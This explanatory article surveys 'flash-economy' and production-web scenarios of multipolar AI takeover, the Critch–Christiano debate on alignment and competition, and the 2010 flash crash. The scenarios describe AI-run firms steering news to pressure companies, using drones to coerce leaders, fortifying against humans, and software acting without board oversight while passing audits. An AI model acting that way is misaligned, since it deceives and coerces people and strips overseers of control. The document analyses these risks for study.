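# Flash-economy stories: fast failure in an economy of many AI-run firms

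## Terms and origins of the flash-economy story

A flash-economy story is a scenario from research on AI risk in which many AI-run organisations trade with each other, take over most production within months and leave humanity unable to stop them. This outcome results from trade and competition among the organisations, and no single system plans it.

The name "flash economy" comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which AI researcher Andrew Critch posted in March 2021 on a web forum about the dangers of advanced AI. It contains several short stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, firm or machine is the cause. The flash economy is the faster version of a story he calls the production web.

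### One system or many, fast or slow

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Critch sorts takeoff stories into a table by how long the period lasts and how many AI-enabled actors hold power. A takeoff is unipolar if there is one such actor and multipolar if there are several. He wrote only about the multipolar half of the table. Six months later, *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compared seven scenarios, two of which fit the cells he left empty.

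| | Unipolar | Multipolar |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | One AI among many buys more computing power, improves itself and pulls ahead until it can defeat the rest | Production web |
| Fast takeoff | A single system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's | Flash economy; flash war, in which a false alarm sets off all-out retaliation |

The extreme case of unipolar power is the singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could qualify. On his account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. The production web is a story about a world without that ability, where nobody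 can call off a competition.

Writers differ on how short a fast takeoff is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, count months, weeks or days as fast and years or decades as slow. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, counts minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. A flash economy that forms over several months is fast on the first scale and moderate on the second.

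It is also unusual for a takeoff story to be both fast and multipolar. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the older terms "hard" and "soft" takeoff combine two variables, speed and the number of AIs. A hard takeoff meant that one AI takes over the world in weeks or months, while a soft takeoff meant that many AIs evolve side by side over years. Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave some reason to link the two variables. They thought a slow takeoff was more likely to end with many powers, because developers would have time to license out copies and competitors would have time to catch up. A flash economy therefore needs progress that is too fast for institutions to keep up with, but not so fast that the first developer wins outright.

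A rough calculation by Turchin and Denkenberger shows how such a middle case could arise. They guess that about 100 teams are working on human-level AI, that all of them are within two years of each other, and that their dates of success are evenly spread, which puts about seven days between one success and the next. They doubt that a week is long enough for the first team's system to gain a decisive lead, since a self-improving system has to test each new version of itself, so they expect several takeoffs at once. The result depends heavily on the even spacing, because a team with a six-month lead would not have rivals so close behind.

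### The slow production web

In Critch's first version, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and technology companies turn it into "management assistant" software. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that hold back fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated companies build a small economy by trading among themselves in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, and together they need nothing from other firms. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous payoffs. Goods become cheap and plentiful. The companies switch to purely digital currencies because human-managed banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace the transactions. The courts offer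 no remedy because antitrust policy relies on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, nobody can shut the facilities down because they are too well defended and people depend on them too much for basic needs. Production then uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

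Critch tells this slow story three times, with different actors but the same ending. In the second version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In the third, some banks automate and keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on spending. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom until stricter countries give way. Critch calls what the versions have in common a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning a social process that keeps its direction no matter which people, firms or machines carry out its steps.

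His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up, which makes the process robust. Whoever is in front tends to choose the path, and different people are in front at different times, which makes it agent-agnostic. Changing the whole group's plan may therefore be an easier way to keep one friend away from the restaurant than holding back that friend.

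In the production web, competitive pressure to produce takes the place of a shared plan. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop that eliminates slower producers and keeps faster ones, whoever they are. If a government closes one company in the web, or engineers give its software better goals that slow it down, rivals take its orders. He therefore expects that aligning or shutting down particular systems will not be enough to stop the process. He still considers such work valuable, and arguably necessary, alongside changes that lower the competitive pressure and give firms more cooperative ways to deal with each other. He does not treat these processes as agents in their own right, nor does he think all of them are harmful. For example, he would endorse competition among private suppliers of regulation if it kept pace with technology.

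One reviewer called the post among the most important pieces on AI doom scenarios, but objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a change they dislike. Another reviewer thought that most of the danger does lie in agents and their goals, and that the post therefore directs attention to the wrong problems. The efficiency objection is stronger against a fast version of the story than a slow one. Competition harms an inefficient company only when its customers leave or its money runs out, and a large company can often put that off for longer than six months.

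### Where the story came from

Critch notes a strong resemblance to Philip K. Dick's 1955 science-fiction story "Autofac". During a world war, engineers in the story set up a network of automatic factories that find raw materials, manufacture goods and deliver them. Five years later the survivors want control back but cannot persuade the network to shut down before it consumes all resources. They get neighbouring factories to fight over scarce materials. In the ruins they discover a factory that launches metal seeds, each of which builds a miniature factory. Dick's story already has rivalry and self-copying industry, but it has no market. The factories run because wartime engineers set them running, and nobody gains or loses customers.

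Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, added the market to the story in his 2016 essay *Ascended Economy?*. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars, and replaces its inventor, its workers, its chief executive and finally its shareholders with algorithms and robots. Each replacement is a good decision for profit. If this happened everywhere, algorithm-run banks would lend to algorithm-run companies that produce for other algorithm-run companies. His smallest model has two firms. One uses steel to make mining robots, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each pays the other with its own product. They could keep expanding without any human customers.

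Alexander then argued against his own model. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, which means all demand leads back to people. Nobody has a motive to finance a closed loop of companies that sell only to each other, so one would form only by accident. He could imagine this happening in a long supply chain. If each of a hundred layers makes a small error in serving the layer below it, the hundredth may serve nothing that a person wants. He also discussed the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, in which software on a blockchain applies the rules and manages the funds, as a form that a company with no humans might one day take. He asked what an economy of such companies would look like after a few hundred years. He doubted that it would ever exist, because he expected superintelligence to emerge in a laboratory before anyone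 could build an economy around it.

Turchin and Denkenberger gave the idea one short paragraph in a catalogue of several dozen AI catastrophes. They placed it among the risks of narrow AI, meaning systems that excel at particular tasks but lack general intelligence, and described it as a superintelligence that market forces create and no agent directs. In their account, it would gradually push people out of existence.

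Critch kept the market and the absence of a planner, and added the claim that different agents can carry out the steps without changing the result. He also shortened the timescale. In his fast version, the organisations are DAOs, and factories begin to cover the Earth little more than a year after the first software release. In September 2021, Clarke and Martin listed "flash economy" separately from the production web. They treated the production web as slower, with more opportunity for people to improve regulation or the AI systems before it is too late.

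Clarke and Martin also classed both stories as outer misalignment, in which a system pursues the objective its developers trained it on, but that objective is not what people want. Critch's wording only partly fits this classification. He writes that "maximizing production" describes the companies' objectives loosely, and that the true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that training tuned for productive business. Nobody in the story could tell from such a network what the company will do once it no longer needs human customers.

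### Four rates behind the word "fast"

The timescale fell from centuries in Alexander's essay to about a year in Critch's fast story. Critch said he was taking no position on exactly how fast the story could play out in reality. The word "fast" covers four different rates, which any estimate has to separate first.

- Growth in AI capability is the rate at which systems get better at tasks. *Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's formula for it: the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.
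- The speed of decisions and deals is the rate at which firms set prices, negotiate and commit themselves. Software can shorten this from weeks to fractions of a second.
- Ownership and control move at a third rate. It covers shares, land, bank accounts and the authority to direct a company, and it often depends on a registrar, a board or a bank.
- Physical production is the rate at which mines, factories, robots and houses come into being.

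Some parts of an economy can change quickly while others change slowly. In the slow production web, deals already happen faster than banks can keep up with, but replacing human workers takes years. An investor with enough money and a fast enough program might buy every cement works in a country within a month, but the purchases would not give the country any more cement. Similarly, a large advance in AI capability does not by itself transfer property to anyone.

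Even careful definitions of takeoff merge the rates of AI progress and economic change. Cotton-Barratt and Ord let takeoff end either when AI far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas or when AI does almost all economically productive work. The second endpoint could come years after the first because it requires contracts, legal control and a great deal of machinery as well as capability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes more distinctions, treating progress in AI capabilities, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion separately.

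Which rate matters most depends on when the point of no return comes, after which people can no longer reverse the transfer of control. If it comes only when machines hold well-defended factories, its timing depends on the speed of construction. If it comes earlier, when people depend on services that they dare not switch off, deals and contracts may be enough to reach it, and those can happen much faster than construction.

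### The response-time test

People can correct a harmful process if they notice it, choose a remedy and carry the remedy out before the point of no return. The process escapes them when

time to the point of no return < detection time + decision time + execution time.

The sum on the right is the response time. Both sides count from the day the process begins.

An invented case shows how the terms interact. Automated trading firms start to buy up a country's grain stores, and after 120 days they hold so much that cutting them off would leave the cities short of bread. Officials notice the pattern after 70 days, need 60 more to agree on a ban and another 20 to enforce it, so the ban takes effect on day 150, 30 days too late. If the firms had to report every purchase, officials might notice after 10 days and enforce the ban by day 90, with 30 days to spare. If the firms then doubled their rate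 of buying, they would reach the point of no return on day 60, and the ban would again be 30 days late. Faster bargaining alone would not shorten the original 120 days as long as trucks and silos set the pace, even if each negotiation took a millisecond instead of an hour.

Forethought expects rapid AI progress to make the left side of the inequality short. The world would have to handle major challenges far faster than its institutions normally work, without time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. This forecast gives no figure for any of the terms.

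A slow process can also escape, because any part of the response to it may fail. In the first version of the production web, detection fails because even the companies' board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. In the third version, some people see the danger and appeal to their governments, but execution fails because the governments find no way to shut the web down short of civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In either case, extra years would have helped only if people had used them to build better means of inspection or control. Critch therefore asks readers not to focus on speed. He argues that robust agent-agnostic processes can arise whether the agents inside them are fast or slow, and that the structure of the interaction makes these processes more or less likely.

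Critch still told fast stories because very fast change could take humanity by surprise, and because machines make the highest proportion of the decisions in a fast story. An automated step is much easier for a computer scientist to specify in technical terms than a board meeting or a parliamentary debate. He suggests that some AI researchers may find it easiest to work out how to prevent the fast story first, and then see what changes when people carry out some of the steps more slowly.

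Cotton-Barratt and Ord reach a similar research priority for a different reason. A fast takeoff leaves little time for safety work once it has begun, so each piece of work that researchers finish beforehand is more valuable. They would not also assume a fast takeoff when setting strategy, because today's decisions may affect how likely one is.

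## What happens in the story, and what it assumes

The fast story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is titled "The Production Web, v.1d: DAOs". Critch dates its events from the day a company releases a piece of software.

### From a new currency to the first mines

On day 1, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency, GasCoin. The currency will gain value if many transactions use it, so CoinMart also releases open-source software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use this software to build DAOs. Each DAO searches the web for profitable business relationships, arranges them by emailing the people involved and takes a cut of the profits in GasCoin. It collects the cut through smart contracts, blockchain programs that make payments automatically when set conditions are met.

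Five DAOs are operating by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Within their first week of bargaining, most of them find that better bargaining algorithms would earn them more GasCoin, so they make deals with human companies for computing power and start to experiment. By day 90, many can model human institutions, including the stock market, extremely reliably and can infer private information from what they observe. Many also run their own AI research programmes.

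One DAO sets up a series of anonymous news sites. Between days 90 and 100, DAO-run sites begin to leak true information about companies, chosen to make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. Other DAOs copy the tactic between days 120 and 180. By day 150, DAOs have business arrangements with almost every major company, and customers get many free goods and services.

Most people do not notice how much of the economy now runs through DAO deals, but well-connected executives and government surveillance agencies do. Before they can organise a response, several DAOs arrange for mining and construction companies to extract raw materials for large, well-defended facilities. Robotics companies agree to let DAOs build the machines that will run these facilities, mostly from designs that DAO research programmes produced between days 90 and 120. Construction begins within the first six months.

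### Free houses and a second year

During months 6 to 12, a DAO that has done well on the stock market buys controlling shares in many major property companies. It builds large numbers of free solar-powered houses, along with farms where robots grow free food. House prices fall, which could turn existing homeowners against the project, so many of them receive cars, yachts or another house. Other DAOs subsidise the building because it improves their public image. News articles selected by DAOs add to the good mood, and some religious leaders call the new wealth a miracle. Certain officials worry, but Critch writes that governments act more slowly and with less coordination than they would in a pandemic, because the DAOs appear to be doing good.

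Early in year two, a news site announces that a DAO has brokered a deal with every nuclear-armed country to get rid of nuclear weapons. Lethal autonomous drones visit some of their leaders to pressure them to comply. Three DAOs, including the one that builds houses, then start covering the Earth with factories that mine materials and build more factories. They agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own in case of a later war. The story then ends like the slow production web story, with people recognising the danger too late to stop it.

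The whole story takes more than a year, and only the last stage is measured in hours, with each new factory taking about six. A crew in the housing project can also finish a house in six hours, but the project needs half a year to reach its full rate.

The drones are odd in a story about trade, because until they appear the DAOs acquire everything through deals, even if some of their partners have read news that a DAO chose for them. Their visits to heads of state are threats of force, and they help remove the most powerful weapons that governments could still have used against the factories. Critch does not say who built the drones or which DAO sent them. Without the drones, Critch would need another reason for every nuclear-armed government to disarm within a year, or those governments would still be armed when the factories begin to spread.

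### The arithmetic of the houses

Critch gives more figures for the houses than for any other part of the story. With help from robots, ten carpenters build one house in six hours. The project starts with about 100,000 carpenters, enough for 10,000 crews. If each crew works one six-hour shift a day, they finish 10,000 houses a day, which matches Critch's figure. As robots replace the carpenters, the rate climbs to 100,000 a day by the end of month 12. A tenfold rise in six months means output doubles about every 55 days.

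Six months at 10,000 houses a day gives about 1.8 million houses, and six months at 100,000 a day would give about 18 million. With four people to a house, the project has housed between 7 million and 72 million people by the end of the first year, which even at the upper end is less than 1% of humanity.

Critch adds that the final rate is fast enough to house about a billion people during their children's lifetimes. At four people to a house, that would take 250 million houses. The crews would need about 68 years to build them at 10,000 a day, but just under seven years at 100,000 a day, so his timescale fits the lower rate better.

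After the point of no return, people in the story cannot stop the DAOs, partly because they depend on them for basic needs. Yet at the start of year two, more than 99% of people still live in houses that no DAO built, so their dependence would have to come from food or from the deals with major companies. Critch gives no quantities for either.

He says the initial 10,000 houses a day roughly equaled the world's previous rate of urban construction. By that figure, the free houses double urban construction at once. If ordinary building continues, the total reaches eleven times its old level within six months. Suppliers of cement, glass, solar panels and building land would have to keep up, and nothing in the story explains how they do.

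### Clarke and Martin's version

Clarke and Martin's retelling of the flash economy ends the same way as the original but starts with a breakthrough that produces general-purpose AI systems. These systems can act autonomously, plan far ahead and use language well, and several of them become superintelligent over several months. The retelling has no CoinMart or DAOs.

| | Critch | Clarke and Martin |
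|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A new currency and free bargaining software | A breakthrough in general-purpose AI |
| Growth in ability | Extremely reliable models of human institutions by day 90 | Several superintelligent systems within months |
| Route to control of industry | Deals, stock-market profits and controlling shares | No account; each system comes to run a large part of an industry |
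| Reason for several winners | DAOs multiply from free software, and three later divide the Earth | Abilities spread between systems before one can win, and groups of systems later divide the Earth |
| Reason governments fail | Popular benefits, favourable news, gifts and threats | States that slow the change fall behind economically, and people depend on the machines |

Each version leaves out a step that the other explains. Critch's DAOs start as bargaining programs and can predict the stock market three months later. He says this is because they buy computing power and do research. In Bostrom's formula, that accounts for optimisation power, but it doesn't explain why recalcitrance would be low enough for a few weeks of research to suffice. Clarke and Martin attribute this step to the breakthrough, so they assume the rapid gain in ability from the outset. They then don't explain how control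 is transferred. A superintelligent system would still need some way to take over a country's electricity supply or building firms, but in their story the systems simply become responsible for them.

Neither version follows the people who deployed the DAOs or trained the superintelligent systems. These people presumably had passwords, contracts and a share of the profits, and they were the first who could have switched a system off. Neither version explains why they did not, or could not.

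Clarke and Martin call the failure outer misalignment, and the objective they have in mind is production and exchange. They consider the slow production web's objective unusually crude compared with those in other slow scenarios, because the systems do not even aim at human approval. They infer that such systems should cause visible accidents early on, so competition has to be especially strong to explain why firms keep deploying them. This is less of a problem for the fast version, because an accident in month four leaves little time for an inquiry before construction begins.

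### Seven premises

The story depends on seven claims, which are easier to test one at a time.

1. **Coupled automated firms produce outcomes that nobody intended.** Each program responds to the offers and prices of the others, and the combined result differs from what any owner wanted. Nobody in the story asks for factories all over the Earth.
2. **Machine-to-machine trade grows from negligible to dominant within months.** DAOs go from five on day 30 to arrangements with almost every major company on day 150. People still sit on one side of many of these early deals, so the story also needs a later shift to trade in which software decides on both sides.
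3. **Control of assets passes to the machines before production grows.** By month six, DAOs have secured raw materials, building work and machinery through contracts, although the physical economy has hardly changed.
4. **Production then expands within months.** The houses come first, followed by factories that build factories.
5. **Institutions respond too late.** Their response time is longer than the time that remains before the point of no return.
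6. **Several systems prevail instead of one.** The DAOs stay close enough in strength that three of them would rather divide the Earth than fight over it.
7. **The systems' objectives conflict with human survival.** They go on producing when production uses up the water, soil and air that people need.

A story with seven premises can be less likely than any one of them. If each had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of holding given those before it, all seven would hold about 21% of the time. The ending depends on some premises more than others. The slow production web reaches the same ending without any sudden growth in trade or production. If one system defeated the rest, the outcome would be unipolar and people might be no safer. But without the conflict over human survival, the same events could leave people rich and alive, even if they had little say in the economy.

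### Would an aligned firm end up in the same place?

Evidence from markets, law and industry bears on most of these premises, but the conflict with human survival depends on the systems' goals. Two AI alignment researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, disputed Critch's treatment of this conflict in the comments below his post. Kosoy pointed out that the management software and the DAOs do not serve the goals of their own users or owners. She thought this looked like the familiar problem of a single AI system working against the person it is supposed to serve, repeated in many firms.

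Christiano uses "aligned" in a narrow sense. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, he defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. An aligned firm in this sense can be as automated as any other, join the same network of trades and produce about as efficiently, so competition need not eliminate it. It differs from a misaligned firm in what it does with the proceeds. Christiano asked Critch where such a firm would use its resources against the interests of its shareholders. If food and oxygen became scarce, its systems would work as hard to secure them as they had worked to secure electricity for the factories. If the whole market were heading for disaster, the software that runs the company would tell the board and ask for help.

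Critch replied that the winners would be organisations with no plan for their resources except to acquire more, because they tend to outcompete organisations that also care about something else, such as people having good relationships with their children. He regarded the result as a failure to reach an agreement, since everyone might prefer a slower economy but anyone who slowed down alone would fall behind.

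Christiano answered with a rough calculation. Suppose that owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, and one owner reinvests only 95% because she spends the rest on human ends. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, her share of it will have fallen by about half. A simple model in which wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate gives an even smaller loss:

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

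Her share falls by 31%, and she is still thousands of times richer than when she started. By this calculation, the cost of caring for people is far too small to drive an aligned firm out of business quickly. But it assumes that everyone earns the same return and keeps what they own. Christiano accepted that competition could do serious harm through war or a race into space without secure property rights. A world in which three DAOs fortify their sectors against each other comes close to those conditions.

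### The price of checking

Critch agreed that keeping people alive would be a small burden in the long run. The advantage he had in mind comes earlier, from operating without human supervision. In his example, a board of directors meets regularly with the software that runs its company and corrects it when it strays. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them. The software warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, perhaps partly because of antitrust law.

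This pressure is stronger the faster firms grow. If a company's output doubles every 55 days, as the housing project's does, a two-day pause for inspection leaves it about 2.5% behind a rival that carries on. One such pause every 55 days adds up to about 15% over a year. That is a real handicap, but customers, insurers or a regulator could make it worth accepting. If each factory can build five more factories in a day, a company that paused for two days would lose most of its position. Critch's mechanism is therefore much more convincing in the last stage of the story than in the first six months, when people still have a chance to prevent that stage.

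He also objected to treating alignment as a yes-or-no matter, noting that one to the power of a million is still one, but 0.9999 to the power of a million is practically zero. The comparison works only if small losses multiply and nothing restores them. Regular inspections would restore some of the loss, so the argument again depends on whether companies keep inspecting. Another commenter suggested that the two men really differed over how much work a check takes. If a small team can check a system in a few days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, and the trouble comes from pressure to skip the check, but if a check takes a large part of the effort that went into training, the technical problem is severe from the beginning.

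Christiano thought that the board's software was plainly misaligned. He wrote that a system that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. The story could still happen, because Christiano expected many businesses to be reasonably happy with such systems, which would appear to do a good job and pass the best audits that people could understand. Commercial incentives might therefore fail to produce safe levels of alignment. But he disputed the cause, because he believed that good enough alignment would prevent the production web, though he saw other dangers from AI that it would not remove.

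Critch tried to show that firms could each serve their owners acceptably and still, together, destroy those owners. He imagined two societies that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a business culture focused mainly on efficiency develops so gradually that leaders see no need to negotiate about it. That society becomes more productive, and the other copies it to keep up. Firms in this culture share the simple aim of production, which Critch argued lets them cooperate across borders more easily than people can agree on their more complicated values.

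Christiano asked for an example of such cooperation. If American and Chinese manufacturers make the same product, an American firm that gives its methods away to Chinese firms will lose ground to one that sells or guards them. Competition should therefore favour firms that bargain hard with each other, and these have as much trouble reaching agreements as everyone else. Critch answered that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. This example shows that such firms can cooperate, but his argument depends on their cooperating better than firms and governments with human aims, which the example does not show.

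Governments also pose a problem for Critch's account. Another participant in the discussion noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had more than $40 trillion of a world economy of over $130 trillion, and China had more than $14 trillion. A few powers could force a slowdown, and if their AI advisers were honest, they would warn the leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. The participant conceded that this would change if AI first let tiny firms or countries match the great powers. Critch remained more pessimistic and saw a 10% or greater chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

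Nearly all of this exchange is about companies with boards and shareholders, which the DAOs in the fast story do not have. Critch describes how the DAOs earn money but never says who owns them. A DAO perfectly aligned with a few owners might look after them and neglect everybody else. Those owners would still need air and water, which gives them a reason to restrain production. But each DAO uses up only part of the air and water, so an owner could gain from her own DAO's output and lose more from everyone else's. Aligned DAOs would have good reason to negotiate a limit on the total used, but in this story they would have to do so within about a year, and with any DAOs that answered to nobody.

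## Flash crashes and other failures of automated trading

Financial markets are a good place to test whether interacting automated firms produce outcomes that nobody intended, because trading programs there have responded to each other's prices for many years and exchanges record every trade. The programs follow narrow rules and are much simpler than the DAOs in Critch's story. If even these programs can produce such outcomes, this premise of the story doesn't depend on advances in AI.

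A flash crash is a steep fall in prices within seconds or minutes, driven largely by automated orders and usually reversed soon after. The best-documented case happened in the United States on 6 May 2010.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each was worth about $50,000. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Prices were already volatile that day, and buyers were becoming scarce, when a large mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect its shareholdings. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly it sold.

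| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts to sell contracts worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who use very fast programs to buy and sell all day, sell about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier; the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The same traders buy and sell more than 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, and add only about 200 to their holdings |
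| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, less than 1% of the morning's level; the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini price stabilises |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades go through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

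The fund company had made a sale of this size before, using a combination of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that time. On 6 May the program finished in about 20 minutes.

Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and people at each firm then had to decide whether to restart them. Some firms carried on, but others traded less or withdrew, and each firm's caution left fewer buyers for everyone else. With few genuine buyers remaining, some sell orders met "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices such as a penny that dealers post without expecting anyone to accept them. Many of the sell orders came from ordinary investors who had left instructions to sell if a share fell to a certain price.

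After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel all trades at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 p.m. price. An investor who had sold at 55% below that price could not have the sale cancelled. In preliminary slides from that month, the SEC and CFTC (2010) counted 326 securities affected by the cancellations. Almost 70% of them were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets and trade like a single share.

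### How the feedback loop worked

The fall in the E-mini fed on itself in five steps.

1. The fund company's program sold contracts in proportion to recent trading volume.
2. High-frequency traders bought many of them. These traders keep very small holdings, so they soon sold again.
3. Much of what they sold went to other high-frequency traders with equally small holdings. Volume rose, although few contracts reached anyone who wanted to keep them.
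4. The program's rule turned the higher volume into larger sales.
5. As the price fell, other buyers withdrew. Each further sale then had fewer buy orders to meet and pushed the price down more.

Volume was misleading in the last seconds before the pause. High-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts, which raised the program's sales target by nine per cent of that number, or 2,430, but their holdings grew by only about 200. Limiting sales to a share of volume was supposed to keep the order from overwhelming the market. It had the opposite effect once other programs could create volume while adding little to their holdings.

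By then a small order could move the price a long way. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, CME Group, described a fall of 12.75 index points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. Several participants had sold a combined 1,100 contracts, roughly equal to all the remaining buy orders. At the start of the day, the same sale would have used up about 1% of the buy orders.

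This fall triggered the exchange's automatic five-second pause, during which participants could enter, change or withdraw orders but not trade. An auction then set the price at which trading resumed. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with bringing buyers back and starting the recovery. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim, since the E-mini stopped falling immediately after the pause. The pause broke the loop at its third and fourth steps, because without trades there was no volume for the program to follow.

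Nobody in this account wanted a crash. The fund company wanted protection against a fall in share prices, the high-frequency traders wanted small profits with little risk, and the firms that withdrew wanted to avoid large losses. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market on that day and many others by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. The following year he pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as "spoofing". Even a manipulator like this wants a profitable price movement, not a collapse across hundreds of unrelated securities. But his case means that part of the selling pressure that day may have come from deliberate deceit, as well as from the reactions of programs that were not designed to deceive.

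### Rival explanations

The public blamed high-frequency trading. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined this claim in *The Flash Crash*, using confidential CFTC records that linked every E-mini trade to an account. The records covered the day of the crash and the three days before it. Of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded, 16 stood out as high-frequency traders because they traded constantly, held small positions and kept returning to a position near zero. These 16 accounted for about 34% of trading volume in the three days before the crash.

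In a 2014 revision, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it through their normal way of trading. When only a few contracts remain on offer at the current best price, these traders buy them and then offer to sell at the next price up. Before the crash, they accounted for about 34% of the buying that accepted sellers' best offers, but about 58% of it for the last 100 contracts before a price rise. They did the reverse before price falls. In a calm market, this brings a price change forward by a few milliseconds at a small cost to slower traders, but in a market already falling, it speeds up the fall.

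The version published in 2017 puts more weight on a different finding. Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in the traders' holdings with changes in price, and found almost the same relationship during the crash as in the three days before it. The programs apparently behaved as they always did, but the amount that somebody needed to buy had grown. During the fall, long-term sellers sold almost 34,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500, so together they could absorb less than a fifth of the difference.

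Most of the rest went to traders who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares or index funds, which carried the fall into the stock market. Programs that worked normally, and had caused no trouble the day before, helped to produce a crash when one unusually large order arrived. This is more useful evidence for the premise about coupled firms than a malfunction would be. But the regulators based part of their account of the E-mini market on an early draft of the study, so the study and the official report are not independent evidence.

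Other researchers, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues summarise, look for the cause in the structure of the market. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argued that the usual link between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down during the crash. Normally, if futures become cheaper than the fund, traders buy the futures and sell the fund until the gap closes. Without that link, sellers of futures can't reach buyers in the fund's market. Ananth Madhavan found that trading was unusually fragmented across venues in the exchange-traded funds whose prices fell to stub quotes.

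Fragmentation cannot be the whole explanation, because E-minis, which fell first, trade on a single exchange. It better explains the absurd prices in individual funds after the E-mini had begun to recover. Tighter coupling may not always make automated systems more dangerous. The connection between futures and shares spread the selling on 6 May, but if Menkveld and Yueshen are right, the fall became worse when that connection failed.

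David Easley and two co-authors found abnormal levels of "order-flow toxicity" in the hours before the crash. This is the risk that a dealer who stands ready to buy and sell is trading with people who know more than the dealer does. Dealers lose money on such trades, so they tend to withdraw when toxicity is high. The finding suggests that the large order arrived in a market that was already fragile. These accounts are compatible. A fragile market, a badly designed order, fast intermediaries with little room for new contracts and scattered trading venues could each have made the fall worse, and removing any one of them might have made the crash much smaller.

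### Price jumps too fast for people

Even the crash of 2010 lasted long enough for people to see it happening. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for much shorter events. They counted a crash when a share's price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when it rose in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or more than a dozen per trading day across the whole market. Some lasted only 25 milliseconds.

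A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues found that the statistics of the events change at around this length. The sizes of events longer than a second follow a power law, in which large moves are rarer than small ones by a regular proportion. Price moves over longer periods follow the same pattern in most markets. The pattern breaks down when the analysis includes shorter events. Events of 100 to 200 milliseconds were also about ten times as common as those of 900 to 1,000 milliseconds. The researchers interpret this as a transition from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

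Their explanation is crowding. In their model, *N* traders watch the last *m* price movements, and each uses whichever of its strategies has worked best recently. There are 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies to choose from. If the strategies outnumber the traders, few traders make the same choice and their orders largely cancel out. The typical size of a price fluctuation, σ, is then about

σ ≈ √*N* × √(1 − *N*/2^(*m*+1)).

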